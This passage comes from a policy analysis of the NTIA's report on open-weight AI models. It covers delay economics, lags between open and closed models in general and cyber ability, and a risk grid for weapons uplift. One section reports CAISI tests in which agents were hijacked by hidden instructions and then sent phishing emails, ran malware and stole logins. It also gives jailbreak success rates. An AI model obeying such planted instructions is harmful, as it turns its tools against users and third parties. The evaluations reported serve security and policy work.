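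These losses would probably build up gradually, and holding back a single model for a few months would cause few of them. Quasi-option value therefore seems to support both short delays for models that might be dangerous and caution about broad, long-lasting bans. It gives hardly any reason to delay a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

#### Learning by releasing

The argument for waiting also depends on how people learn. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the information arrives whether or not anyone builds on the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. The case for some development is stronger under what they call dependent learning, where people can learn the consequences of a development only by starting it. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed. But Fisher and Hanemann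 thought that people usually learn about environmental damage from research that does not require the development to go ahead.

The NTIA's claim that a ban would destroy research is partly right, because some research depends on a model's release. Testers can study a model's knowledge of biology beforehand, but they can't fully observe how society will use it.

Fisher and Hanemann added that even when learning depends on development, the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information. An oil company can drill a few wells and stop, but a developer cannot publish weights on a small scale, because one public copy is enough for everyone. The developer can approximate a small trial by first offering the model through an API or giving the weights to selected researchers, but it will miss some of what people would do with public weights.

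#### A numerical illustration

The figures in this example are invented and do not come from the NTIA. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 2% chance that the model is harmful. If it is, publishing it at any time causes a single harm of size L.

If the developer publishes at once, the expected value is 20 − 0.02L.

The developer could instead wait one period and test the model, giving up a benefit of 10. If the model is harmful, the tests reveal it with probability d, and the developer never publishes. If the tests find no harm, the developer publishes in the second period. The expected value of waiting is 10(1 − 0.02d) − 0.02(1 − d)L.

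Waiting is better than publishing at once when L is greater than 10 + 500/d. This threshold is 510 if the tests always detect a harmful model (d = 1) and 1,010 if they detect only half of harmful models (d = 0.5). The table gives the expected values for three sizes of harm.

| Cost of the harm (L) | Publish at once | Wait, perfect tests (d = 1) | Wait, weak tests (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
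| 800 | 4 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,200 | −4 | 9.8 | −2.1 |

If the harm is 800, publishing at once has a positive expected value, so a developer who ignored the chance to learn would publish. Waiting is worth more than twice as much as publishing at once if the tests are perfect, but less than half as much if they are weak.

The developer can also refuse to publish, which has a value of zero. At L = 1,200, waiting with weak tests is better than publishing at once, but refusing is better still. If the tests detect only half of harmful models, waiting is never the best choice here. The developer should publish at once when L is below 1,000 and refuse when it is above 1,000. For waiting to be best at any level of harm, the tests must detect at least slightly more than half of harmful models.

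Weak monitoring undermines both the case for relying on monitoring and the case for delay, because a delay is worth its drawbacks only if people learn enough from it to change their decision. Both the NTIA and its critics therefore had reason to want better tests.

The example leaves out competitors. If another developer publishes an equally harmful model during the delay, waiting prevents less harm. The example also assumes that someone can estimate L and weigh it against the benefits. MIRI would object to this, because it argued that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on the public without its consent.

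### Reactions in 2024

Much of the early coverage presented the report as a victory for open models. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, wrote that the White House was coming out in favour of open-source AI. Alan Davidson, the head of the NTIA, told him that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report took a more balanced view. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* overstated the NTIA's conclusion by reporting that it had found weights should be publicly available. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* more accurately described the report as inconclusive on whether restrictions were needed.

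In its fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) advised against restricting weights "for currently available systems", a qualification that left open whether to restrict the next generation of models.

Companies with an interest in open models welcomed the report. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, told Nextgov that it should speed up investment in open-source AI. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, praised the decision not to restrict weights and quoted the recommendation to monitor them. Mozilla asked the government to invest more in open-source AI as a counterweight to the largest technology companies.

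Several civil-society groups approved of both the recommendation and its reasoning. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, said that many of the supposed reasons for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. He also welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity, because rules for a fast-changing technology need to be flexible. *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), by Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, endorsed the focus on marginal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared the approach to established risk management in cybersecurity.

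In March, MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had argued against open release, but the political climate did not favour them. O'Brien noted that JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, had strongly supported open-source AI and had warned that the heads of large technology companies wanted regulations that could protect their own position.

Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, defended the recommendation in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* and denied that the NTIA was merely proposing to "wait and see". He thought the government should not restrict the publication of weights without evidence, but that it had to invest soon in the staff and infrastructure to assess the harms. To address harmful uses, he called for testing requirements, privacy legislation, bans on some uses of AI and the enforcement of civil rights law.

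## The lag between closed and open models as an early warning

The NTIA's early warning is more useful the longer open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. If a closed model becomes able to break into computer networks in April, and open models usually trail by six months, officials have until about October to prepare.

### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

The NTIA's *Recommendations* defines a leading indicator as a sign of the risks, benefits and capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have but will have later. The abilities of closed models are one such sign. The NTIA also wanted officials to compare how open and closed models perform on complex tasks over time, so that they could tell when a particular open model was about to catch up with or overtake a closed one.

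The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when leading closed models achieve a capability and when open-weight models do. A shorter runway gives policymakers less time to respond. Because nobody can recall published weights, a restriction works best before the runway ends.

At least one commenter in 2024 thought the lag was long. The Center for AI Policy compared the benchmark scores of leading open and closed models and told the NTIA that the open models were about a year and a half behind.

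The method works only if closed models gain a dangerous ability before open models do. If the first model with that ability is open, as could happen with biological design tools such as Evo, officials get no advance warning. They also have to assume that future lags will resemble past ones, because when a closed model gains a new ability, nobody yet knows how long open developers will need to match it.

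### How to calculate a lag

The analyst first chooses a measure of ability, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The rest is a subtraction, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out plainly. For an open model with score S that came out on date D,

lag = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached a score of S or more.

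The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number and can be used to estimate the lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K2.6, the lag is 153 days, or about five months.

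This result depends on a small difference in scores. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have been the match and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both closed models. The average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the leading open-weight models at three months, or about 7 ECI points. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson updated the estimate on 29 May 2026 and found an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this as a slight widening. Some of the change may come from Epoch's revisions to the index scores. Between the two sets of data, OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 to 147, while GPT-5 stayed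 at 150.

The lag can also seem longer when measured in points than in months. Epoch compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so someone working from the points could easily conclude that open models were much more than four months behind.

A more serious limitation for early warning is that the formula gives only the age of the closed model that an open model has matched, and leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. In June 2026, yaroslavvb applied it to an Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the formula can't show how long open models will take to reach that score.

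*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* sets a series of accuracy levels on one benchmark and measures how long it took an open model to reach each level after the first closed model did. This makes it easier to see which levels open models have yet to reach, but the analysis had very little data to extrapolate from.

### The British tests of cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organisations' data to put the general lag between closed and open models at four to eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was UK AISI's first public analysis of the lag in cyber ability. The most capable models in the institute's tests had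 always been closed.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out how a program works without its source code. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest would normally need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model attacks on its own from beginning to end. UK AISI gave the most detail about "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model normally made ten attempts, and the institute averaged how far it got.

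GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. On the cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks, a lag of five months. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber ability even at release.

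UK AISI concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had shortened.

UK AISI treated the results from the ranges as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Attackers might be able to fix the second problem with better software around the model. The institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

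The lag in ability also doesn't reflect differences in price. A full-length attempt at the cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models. UK AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about seventy with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and so may do more harm with a less capable model than the lag suggests.

### CAISI's evaluations

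The US government's measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST that tests AI models. Starting in September 2025, it published a series of evaluations of Chinese models, nearly all of them open-weight.

#### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first evaluation covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance. NIST did not express the gap in months in its announcement.

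The Trump administration presented the result as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The NTIA had instead asked how soon a dangerous ability would become available to everyone.

In December 2025, CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its performance relative to GPT-5 depended heavily on the subject. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% and even gpt-oss solved 49.5%. On a test of advanced school mathematics, however, it scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%.

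#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported on 1 May 2026 that it lagged closed models by about eight months. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI reached this figure with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

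p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI weighted five fields equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time.

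DeepSeek had become cheaper since the first evaluation. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI did not state a lag in months, but subtracting the release dates gives just over six months overall, in line with press reports, and a little over four months for cyber. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's separate cyber tasks.

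#### Security and safeguards

CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could hijack the models when they worked as AI agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. An agent is hijacked when it reads a message containing hidden instructions and follows them. In the September 2025 tests, agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

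GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

R1-0528 was also easy to jailbreak. With a common technique, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it helped with all ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (a method of attacking a software flaw) when CAISI presented them without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

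These refusal rates measure only how easily someone can misuse the models through prompts. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its capabilities matter more for the NTIA's purposes.

CAISI also measured censorship and popularity. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking endorsed about 26% of the party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but few people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking in its first month.

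Hijacking and censorship mainly affect people who choose to use a model. They are good reasons for a hospital or government agency to be careful about which model it installs, but they are weak evidence of whether publishing the weights helps an attacker. Only the capability tests in these evaluations serve as the early warning that the NTIA proposed.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates. The overall lag for GLM-5.2 comes from release dates, as explained above.

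| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, average | Capabilities index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models, average | Capabilities index | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Over 7 |
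| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Nearly 7 |

#### The choice of benchmark

Open models have caught up faster in some skills than in others. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, close to the best closed models. On a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the models, so an index that relies on such tests will understate the lag. Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

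For an early warning, officials need to know how far open models lag behind closed ones in the dangerous ability itself. They can use a general index to estimate how fast open developers are moving, but UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

#### Tuning to public tests

Developers can make a model look better than it is by training it on material that resembles well-known benchmarks, or by reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the leading closed models.

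To guard against flattering results, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores and included tests that developers could not easily have trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points (74% to 79%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public software-engineering benchmark, but by 16 points (44% to 60%) on PortBench, a private one that CAISI had built. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

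A private test can be unrepresentative too, and outsiders can't check it. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark, which makes it less likely that CAISI set up the model badly.

#### Which date to use

The NTIA measures the runway from when a closed model achieves a capability. The published estimates measure it from the model's release, because outsiders rarely know what the model could do before then. A company may have had the model for months before releasing it, so officials who test it during that time get a longer warning than the estimates imply. The NTIA noted that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, planned to test leading models before and after release.

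The runway also has two possible end dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The runway ends only when the weights are published, because until then the company can control access. Neither date depends on when a laboratory tests the model, which may be weeks later.

#### Drawing out ability

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a special prompt from Z.ai. Other testers may give the model more attempts, more time or better tools. Attackers can also fine-tune an open model for their purpose, so an ordinary test may reveal a capability only after people have begun to use it.

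CAISI disabled some of the safeguards on the closed models in its capability tests so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for a warning, because an open model that catches up will not have those safeguards, but the results don't show how much help an ordinary user can currently get from a closed model.

#### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking is uncertain for much the same reasons. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had shortened, while Epoch found that the lag in general ability had lengthened slightly. CAISI's chart showed Chinese models falling further behind American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency might have a political agenda, and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI is in an awkward position, since it measures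 the gap for an administration that wants American AI to lead. This is less of a worry because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and UK AISI got a similar result for GLM-5.2's cyber ability.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 point to a longer lag. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a Mozilla estimate. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap might grow to nine months and reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

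The article gave two reasons. The US government had tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia, which made it harder for Chinese companies to train models. American companies were also getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several of them deny it. If distillation matters, American companies have some control over the lag between closed and open models, because they can make their closed models harder to copy.

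The nine-month figure is a prediction. Part of the apparent decline comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its index. A range of four to eight months fits most of the 2026 measurements, and the shorter end fits cyber ability better.

### The lag and the speed of government

The NTIA's report is one measure of how fast the government works. The agency published it nine months after the executive order and 155 days after the request for comment appeared in the Federal Register.

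If open models had been a year and a half behind closed ones, as the Center for AI Policy thought, a nine-month process would have taken half of that time. With a lag of eight months, it would have ended a month after open models caught up, and with a lag of four months, five months after. The process produced only advice, so any binding restriction would have taken longer.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the NTIA's plan. The agency had to study the subject from the beginning, but under its plan, officials would choose warning signs and possible responses in advance. When a warning came, they would only need to test the model, choose a response and carry it out.

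Testing can be quick. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out and published it nine days later. It had taken 36 days to publish its results for Kimi K2 Thinking. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally". The same writer called American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic.

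Most of CAISI's published evaluations also came too late for the NTIA's purpose, because they covered open-weight models that people could already download. Such tests are useful for checking how long the lag was, and defenders can learn from them what criminals now have.

### A dated case: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. The NTIA had this sort of leading indicator in mind, because open models could not yet match these results but might soon.

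Officials then needed to estimate how soon open models would catch up. On 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Counted from April, that lag meant an open model might match Mythos Preview between September and November.

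GLM-5.2 came out less than two weeks later and was still far behind. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

Kimi K3 came closer. The two governments' institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

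The cyber range result was less reassuring. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had given it access to a network. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the range has no active defenders, doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate route to the target.

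How much warning officials had therefore depends on which ability worried them. An open developer took about three months from the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to produce a model that could complete such an attack even once. By late July, open models had not caught up in completing the attack reliably or in taking full control of a browser through a known flaw. The best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

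TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights. In late November, about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Tom's Hardware still described Chinese models as falling short in cybersecurity. This suggests that Strait's estimate may have been too short for the most advanced abilities, though a journalist's summary is weaker evidence than new tests would be.

If the US government had started a consultation on 1 May in response to the April results, and taken as long as the NTIA did, it would have published its advice on 3 October. By then, according to Moonshot's timetable, Kimi K3 would have been available to anyone for about two months.

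## Risk indicators, thresholds and the report's worked example

A new ability in a closed model is a useful warning only if officials have already decided which abilities worry them and what they might do in response. The NTIA wanted the government to decide both in advance for each risk and record them in a portfolio of risk cases.

### The risk portfolio

For each risk, the NTIA wanted the portfolio to contain at least one leading indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of policies that could reduce the risk. When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government should consider adopting one or more of the policies, but no ban takes effect automatically.

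Indicators can be technical or social. Officials might measure how well AI agents can act on the outside world, how often a model makes things up, or how racially biased its output is. They might also track how many people have adopted a system, or how easily people can get a material that becomes more dangerous when combined with AI. The NTIA wanted the portfolio to include unlikely risks as well as likely ones.

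The NTIA was less clear about when to count the benefits of open models. It wanted officials to consider the benefits fully when setting thresholds, but it also described a crossed threshold as the point where the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. If a threshold already accounts for the benefits, officials would get no warning until the case for acting was already strong. A lower threshold based on risk alone would suit an early-warning system better. Officials could begin preparing when an indicator reached it, and weigh the benefits before restricting anything.

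The responses need not involve the model. The NTIA asked officials to consider, for each risk, whether it would be better to intervene later in the chain of events leading to harm. Its examples included better filters for phishing emails, moderation on online platforms and limits on access to weapons-related datasets.

### Choosing which models to watch

Officials also have to decide which models to examine. The executive order relied partly on size, but the NTIA expected any single number to become outdated as algorithms, processors and model designs improved. A size limit can include the weaker of two models and miss the stronger one, as the results of Llama 3 8B and the larger Llama 2 70B had shown. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The NTIA also thought personal computers might one day train models comparable to the most advanced of 2024.

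The NTIA accepted numerical measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. For the closer look, it proposed ten factors:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the computing resources needed for training;
3. the training data, including its quality, its confidentiality and how hard it would be to reproduce;
4. the model's architecture and training methods;
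5. the range of tasks it can perform;
6. specific uses that would cause harm;
7. how many people, organisations and systems use the model or feel its effects;
8. its ability to do things its developer did not explicitly train it to do;
9. its measured performance on particular tasks; and
10. the kinds of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data.

The list corrects the main fault of a size limit by including what a model can do. But the NTIA gave the factors no weights or cut-off points, and said only that their importance would vary with the situation, so two officials could apply the list to the same model and disagree about whether to monitor it.

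The factors also become known at different times. Before release, a developer knows its model's size, data and design, and testers can measure its abilities. But nobody can count the users until people have downloaded the weights, which is too late to decide whether the developer should publish them. Before then, officials could at best estimate the number from the popularity of an earlier model or a hosted version.

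### The monitoring template

In an appendix, the NTIA used one risk to show how a portfolio might operate. The risk is that AI models enable more people to make a weapon, and with smaller teams, so that a malicious person inside the United States becomes more likely to make and use one. The NTIA distinguished this from the risk that expert scientists use AI to invent more powerful weapons.

The template has two indicators. The first is how much specialised training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate to none. The second is how tightly the law and suppliers control the necessary materials, from those that only licensed buyers can get from licensed sellers to those that anyone can find in a local shop or through an internet search.

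Specialists would collect the evidence by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models. They would judge how much each model helps and whether it finds a method that uses more easily available materials. A model can therefore change both indicators.

The two indicators form a grid of 16 cells. Each cell contains one or more numbered options:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model;
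- 2: restrict access to specific materials;
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | **1 or 2** | 2 |
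| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell in bold is the NTIA's own example, in which someone with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier. The NTIA says the government should then consider restricting either certain classes of models or the materials.

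The grid is less restrictive than it looks, although restricting models appears in 11 of its 16 cells and doing nothing in only three. Restricting materials also appears in 11 cells, and in nine of them the agency could choose it instead of restricting models. The agency may also decide against every option in a cell. The cells are not equally likely, since a model would have to be far more capable to help an average person make a weapon than to help a scientist.

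Restricting models is the only option in two cells, where the law already heavily regulates the materials but an average person or a hobbyist could still make the weapon. In the master's column, heavy regulation of the materials changes the entry from "1 or 2" to "0". The grid implies that the government can sometimes regulate materials instead of restricting AI models, but that this is not enough once people with little training can make the weapon.

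The NTIA said it meant the template to show how a decision might work and was not proposing these particular thresholds or responses. It wanted subject-matter experts to maintain the real risk cases and deferred to agencies that already monitored AI risks in their own fields.

### Problems with the grid

#### Total risk and added risk

The grid includes at most one of the three comparisons in the NTIA's test of marginal risk, the comparison with other technology. The grid's heading refers to people "enabled by AI" to make a weapon, so a careful evaluator might leave out those who could make one with a search engine. But neither indicator measures what publishing the weights adds to the risk.

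Suppose that ten published models can already help a hobbyist make a certain weapon, and a developer wants to publish an eleventh that is no better at it. The eleventh model falls in the same column as the others, where every cell includes restricting models, but it has no marginal risk under the NTIA's test.

The grid's one advantage over the test is its fixed baseline, since its columns stay the same as developers publish new models.

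Officials could measure both total and added risk by using the grid twice, first for the best model people can already download and then for the new one. If the new model lowers the training needed from a master's degree to a bachelor's degree, the change of column is the added risk. If the column stays the same, officials would do better to consider materials or other defences.

#### Open and closed models together

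Option 1 covers both open weights and access to closed models. The President had asked whether to treat open-weight models differently, but no option in the grid restricts only them. Option 3 covers only closed models, so it is an odd choice for the top right-hand cell, where someone with a doctorate can use easily available materials. That cell allows controls on fine-tuning closed models but no restriction on open weights, so the person could fine-tune an open model instead.

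#### Missing quantities

The grid treats all weapons alike, whether they could kill one person or thousands. The NTIA suggested keeping separate profiles for different risks, which would help, but it did not say how the seriousness of a weapon should affect the response. The template also leaves out the models' benefits, which the agency wanted officials to consider.

The template also doesn't define when a person counts as able to make a weapon. Officials would need to know whether one success is enough, or whether half of the people with a certain level of training must succeed. Without a required success rate, they can't place an experiment's results on the grid.

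### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

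The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory without technical guidance. The models were all closed but ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous content. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

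The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through each task. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of significance.

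#### Which cell does the result support?

The trial's participants would belong in one of the two left-hand columns, with the average person or the hobbyist, but the trial does not establish a single cell. It tested general laboratory skills, and the researchers warned against concluding that participants could have carried out a whole project of this kind by themselves. It also provides no evidence about the row, because the researchers supplied the materials.

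Even if we treat the core tasks as a stand-in for making a weapon, the answer depends on the threshold. The rules in this table are invented for illustration.

| Possible threshold | Result of the trial | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one novice succeeds with AI | 4 of 77 succeeded | Yes |
| At least 10% of novices succeed with AI | 5.2% succeeded | No |
| AI significantly increases the success rate | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No |
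| AI at least doubles the success rate | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 | Not on the estimate, but not ruled out |

Under the first rule, the result falls in the left half of the grid, where every cell includes restricting models. The rule would therefore recommend restrictions even though five novices succeeded with the internet alone. A rule based on the difference between the groups avoids this mistake and fits the idea of marginal risk much better.

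The result therefore only weakly supports doing nothing about these particular models. The grid lists "do nothing" only for people with at least a master's degree, and it has no column for the finding that AI does not enable anyone new.

#### How much the trial could detect

The support is weak because few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

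To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they planned after seeing the results. It suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also make success less likely.

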